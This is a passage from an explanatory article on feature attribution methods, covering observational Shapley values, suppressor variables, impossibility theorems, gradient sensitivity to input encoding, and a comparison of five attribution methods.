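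For scientific discovery they prefer observational values. They took real gene-activity data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They trained a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. The observational ranking found more of the 40 genes. A biologist would rather test all the genes in such a group than only those the model picked.

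In a model that predicted deaths within five years, body mass index got a sizeable observational value even though it wasn't an input. Such a value is misleading about the model's formula, but it could help reveal that a model relies on a sensitive feature indirectly, through correlated features.

### Features that help without being predictive

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that matching the predictions isn't enough. They say that interpreting a model also requires knowing how its data arose, because a useful input may be unrelated to the label, like the pixel that recorded only the lighting. They call such an input a suppressor variable. For example, if blood pressure indicates a disease but also depends on age, a model may need a patient's age to adjust for its effect on blood pressure, even if the disease is equally common at all ages.

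Haufe and colleagues list many methods, including plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, whose high attributions don't justify concluding that a feature is associated with the label, though people often read them that way. A large weight on a protected attribute could even cancel that attribute's influence on another feature. If the loan form understated men's incomes, a positive weight on being male might correct the error, and switching gender would still move the log-odds by 1.8. So switching gender shows that the model treats otherwise identical applications differently, but not why.

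A model for the disease arguably does use the patient's age, because it would predict worse without it. Haufe and colleagues accept that performance would drop, but they see this as a reason to distrust tests that remove features. Which view is right depends on the purpose. A developer who wants to drop unneeded inputs has to know that the model needs age, while a scientist looking for causes of the disease has to know that age isn't one of them. Haufe and colleagues therefore recommend stating the question formally before designing a method to answer it.

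### What the impossibility theorems rule out

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, later published in *PNAS*), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues ask what a user can learn from an attribution about a model's behaviour near an input, such as whether raising a feature would raise the output or whether the output responds to the feature at all.

The theorems cover methods that are complete and linear. If the baseline consists of several inputs, completeness uses the model's average output over them. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley-based method SHAP meet both conditions.

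There are also two assumptions. The baseline must include feature values outside the range the user is asking about. The class of possible models must include, for any behaviour inside that range, a model that behaves that way and continues outside the range in straight pieces. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption for piecewise linear behaviour.

Under these assumptions, one can pick any behaviour near the input and any number, and some model has that behaviour and gets that number as its score. Take a single feature with an input of 1 and a baseline of 0. Let the output be $1 - x$ for $x$ between 0.8 and 1.2, so that raising the feature lowers the output. By completeness, the score is $f(1) - f(0) = -f(0)$. A straight line can join the output at 0.8 to any value at 0, so we can choose $f(0)$ freely:

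| $f(0)$ | Score at $x = 1$ | Slope at $x = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 5 | −5 | −1 |

A positive score doesn't imply that raising the feature helps, and a score of zero doesn't imply that the feature has no effect. Any rule that uses such scores to distinguish two kinds of local behaviour does no better than random guessing.

"No better" refers to the worst models in the class, which may not be typical. Bilodeau and colleagues also give an average result for the curves $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. With $n = 2$, an input of 1 and a baseline split equally between −0.8 and 0.8, the score is $0.36a - 1$ and the slope is $2a - 1$. Their signs disagree when $a$ is between 0.5 and about 2.8, which happens 31% of the time.

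The models in these proofs agree near one input but can make different predictions on real data elsewhere, so the theorems don't establish that attributions can differ between models with the same predictions. Sarpong and Commey summarise the result as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. That is a different claim, because Integrated Gradients and SHAP satisfy completeness and linearity.

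Plain gradients aren't complete, so the theorems don't apply to them. Bilodeau and colleagues state that the gradient can always be used to determine whether sufficiently small changes to a feature matter. This is true of any one differentiable model, but how small the changes must be depends on the model. Suppose a user wants to distinguish models whose output moves by more than $\delta\varepsilon$ when the feature changes by up to $\delta$ from models whose output moves by at most $\delta\varepsilon/2$. If the slope changes by at most $K$ per unit change in the feature, the gradient reliably distinguishes them when $\delta \le \varepsilon / 2K$.

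The experiments used ordinary trained networks, ten for each of five tabular and three image datasets. The researchers changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions had predicted the effect. Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, and Bilodeau and colleagues suspect the reason is that networks for tabular data are simpler. No method clearly beat guessing on images. This is a problem for the defence of gradients too, because gradients should be best at predicting the effect of a slight change to a single pixel.

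They recommend running the model directly on changed inputs. Suppose the output can change by at most $L$ per unit, and the user wants to detect whether it moves by $\varepsilon$ anywhere within a distance $\delta$. With $n$ random queries, they give the chance of detection as

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n} .$$

For $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five queries give 92%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that, for ten pixels of a possible watermark, a detection rate above 90% requires about 20,000 queries. Direct intervention is therefore practical for a few chosen features, but not for searching a whole image without some idea of what to look for.

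### Recoding the inputs

A gradient also depends on how people encode the inputs. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then built a second network for the same pictures recoded from −1 to 0. If the recoding adds a constant vector $m$ to every picture, subtracting $w^\top m$ from the constant of each first-layer unit compensates exactly:

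$$w^\top (x + m) + (b - w^\top m) = w^\top x + b .$$

The two networks therefore give the same output for every picture and have the same input gradients. Gradient times Input gave different maps, because it multiplies the gradient by the recoded pixel values. Integrated Gradients also gave different maps with a baseline of zero, which represented black in the first coding and white in the second. With a black image as the baseline, Integrated Gradients gave identical maps, because the baseline's pixel values change with the coding.

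Kindermans and colleagues then used a pattern of boxes as the constant $m$. This time, the boxes appeared in the Integrated Gradients maps even when the baseline set every pixel to the lowest value in the data. Adding the same pattern to the original baseline would have avoided the problem, but only a user who knew about the recoding could do that.

The same trick works on the loan form. If the bank codes women as 0 and men as 2, and lowers the model's constant by 0.9, every decision stays the same. The Gradient times Input score for the woman's gender goes from −0.9 to 0, as if her gender had played no part. But the weight on gender is still 0.9, and switching her gender still moves the log-odds by 1.8.

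### Attribution as a weighting of inputs

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, consider the usual axioms too restrictive and start from the simplest possible models instead. Each of these models outputs 1 inside a box-shaped region of the input space and 0 outside it. The user first decides what score each feature should get for every box.

Sums of boxes can approximate any continuous model, so two requirements extend these scores to all continuous models. The scores for a weighted sum of models must be the same weighted sum of their scores. And if one model's outputs approach another's at every input, its scores must approach the other's too. Every method that meets these requirements has the form

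$$\phi_k(x, f) = \int f(z)\, d\mu_{k,x}(z),$$

where $\mu_{k,x}$ assigns weights, possibly negative, to regions of the input space. To choose an attribution method is to choose which inputs count and by how much. One option averages the output over inputs that share the value of feature $k$, drawing the other features without regard to it. Another draws them only from realistic combinations. This is the same choice as between interventional and observational Shapley values.

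Under this formula, two models have the same scores if all the weight is on realistic inputs and the models agree there on the output being explained. If some weight is on other inputs, a developer can manipulate the scores by changing the model's outputs at those inputs.

Plain gradients don't fit the framework because of the sine-wave problem. Integrated Gradients doesn't fit it either. With a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 1)$, adding $\varepsilon \sin\big(m(x_1 - x_2)\big)$ to a model leaves its output unchanged along the path from baseline to input, but adds $m\varepsilon$ to the score for $x_1$ and subtracts $m\varepsilon$ from the score for $x_2$. SmoothGrad does fit if the model accepts the noisy inputs, because it can be rewritten as a weighted sum of outputs.

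A drawback of the framework is that Taimeskhanov and Garreau no longer require an unused feature to score zero. If the scores are average outputs, every feature scores 1 when the model always outputs 1. They also leave the user to choose the weights, so the user still has to decide whether unrealistic inputs should count.

### How the methods compare

The table shows whether the results of five methods for explaining a softmax classifier stay the same under four changes: a common shift of the logits, a change to the model's outputs away from realistic inputs, a ripple that barely changes any output, and a constant shift of the inputs that the first layer compensates for. The tangent projection is applied to the log-odds gradient, and the direct intervention measures the change in log-odds.

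| Method | Common shift | Changes off the data | Small, fast ripple | Constant input shift | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit gradient | No | No | No | Yes | How does one class's score respond to a tiny change in each input? |
| Log-odds gradient | Yes | No | No | Yes | How do the odds of the class respond to a tiny change in each input, realistic or not? |
| Tangent projection | Yes | Yes, if the tangent directions are exact | No | Yes | How do the odds respond to tiny realistic changes? |
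| Integrated Gradients | Only for a shift-invariant output | No | No | Only if the baseline shifts too | How does the change in output since the baseline divide among the features? |
| Direct intervention | Yes | Yes, if the changed input is realistic | Nearly | Yes | What would the model predict if these features had other values? |
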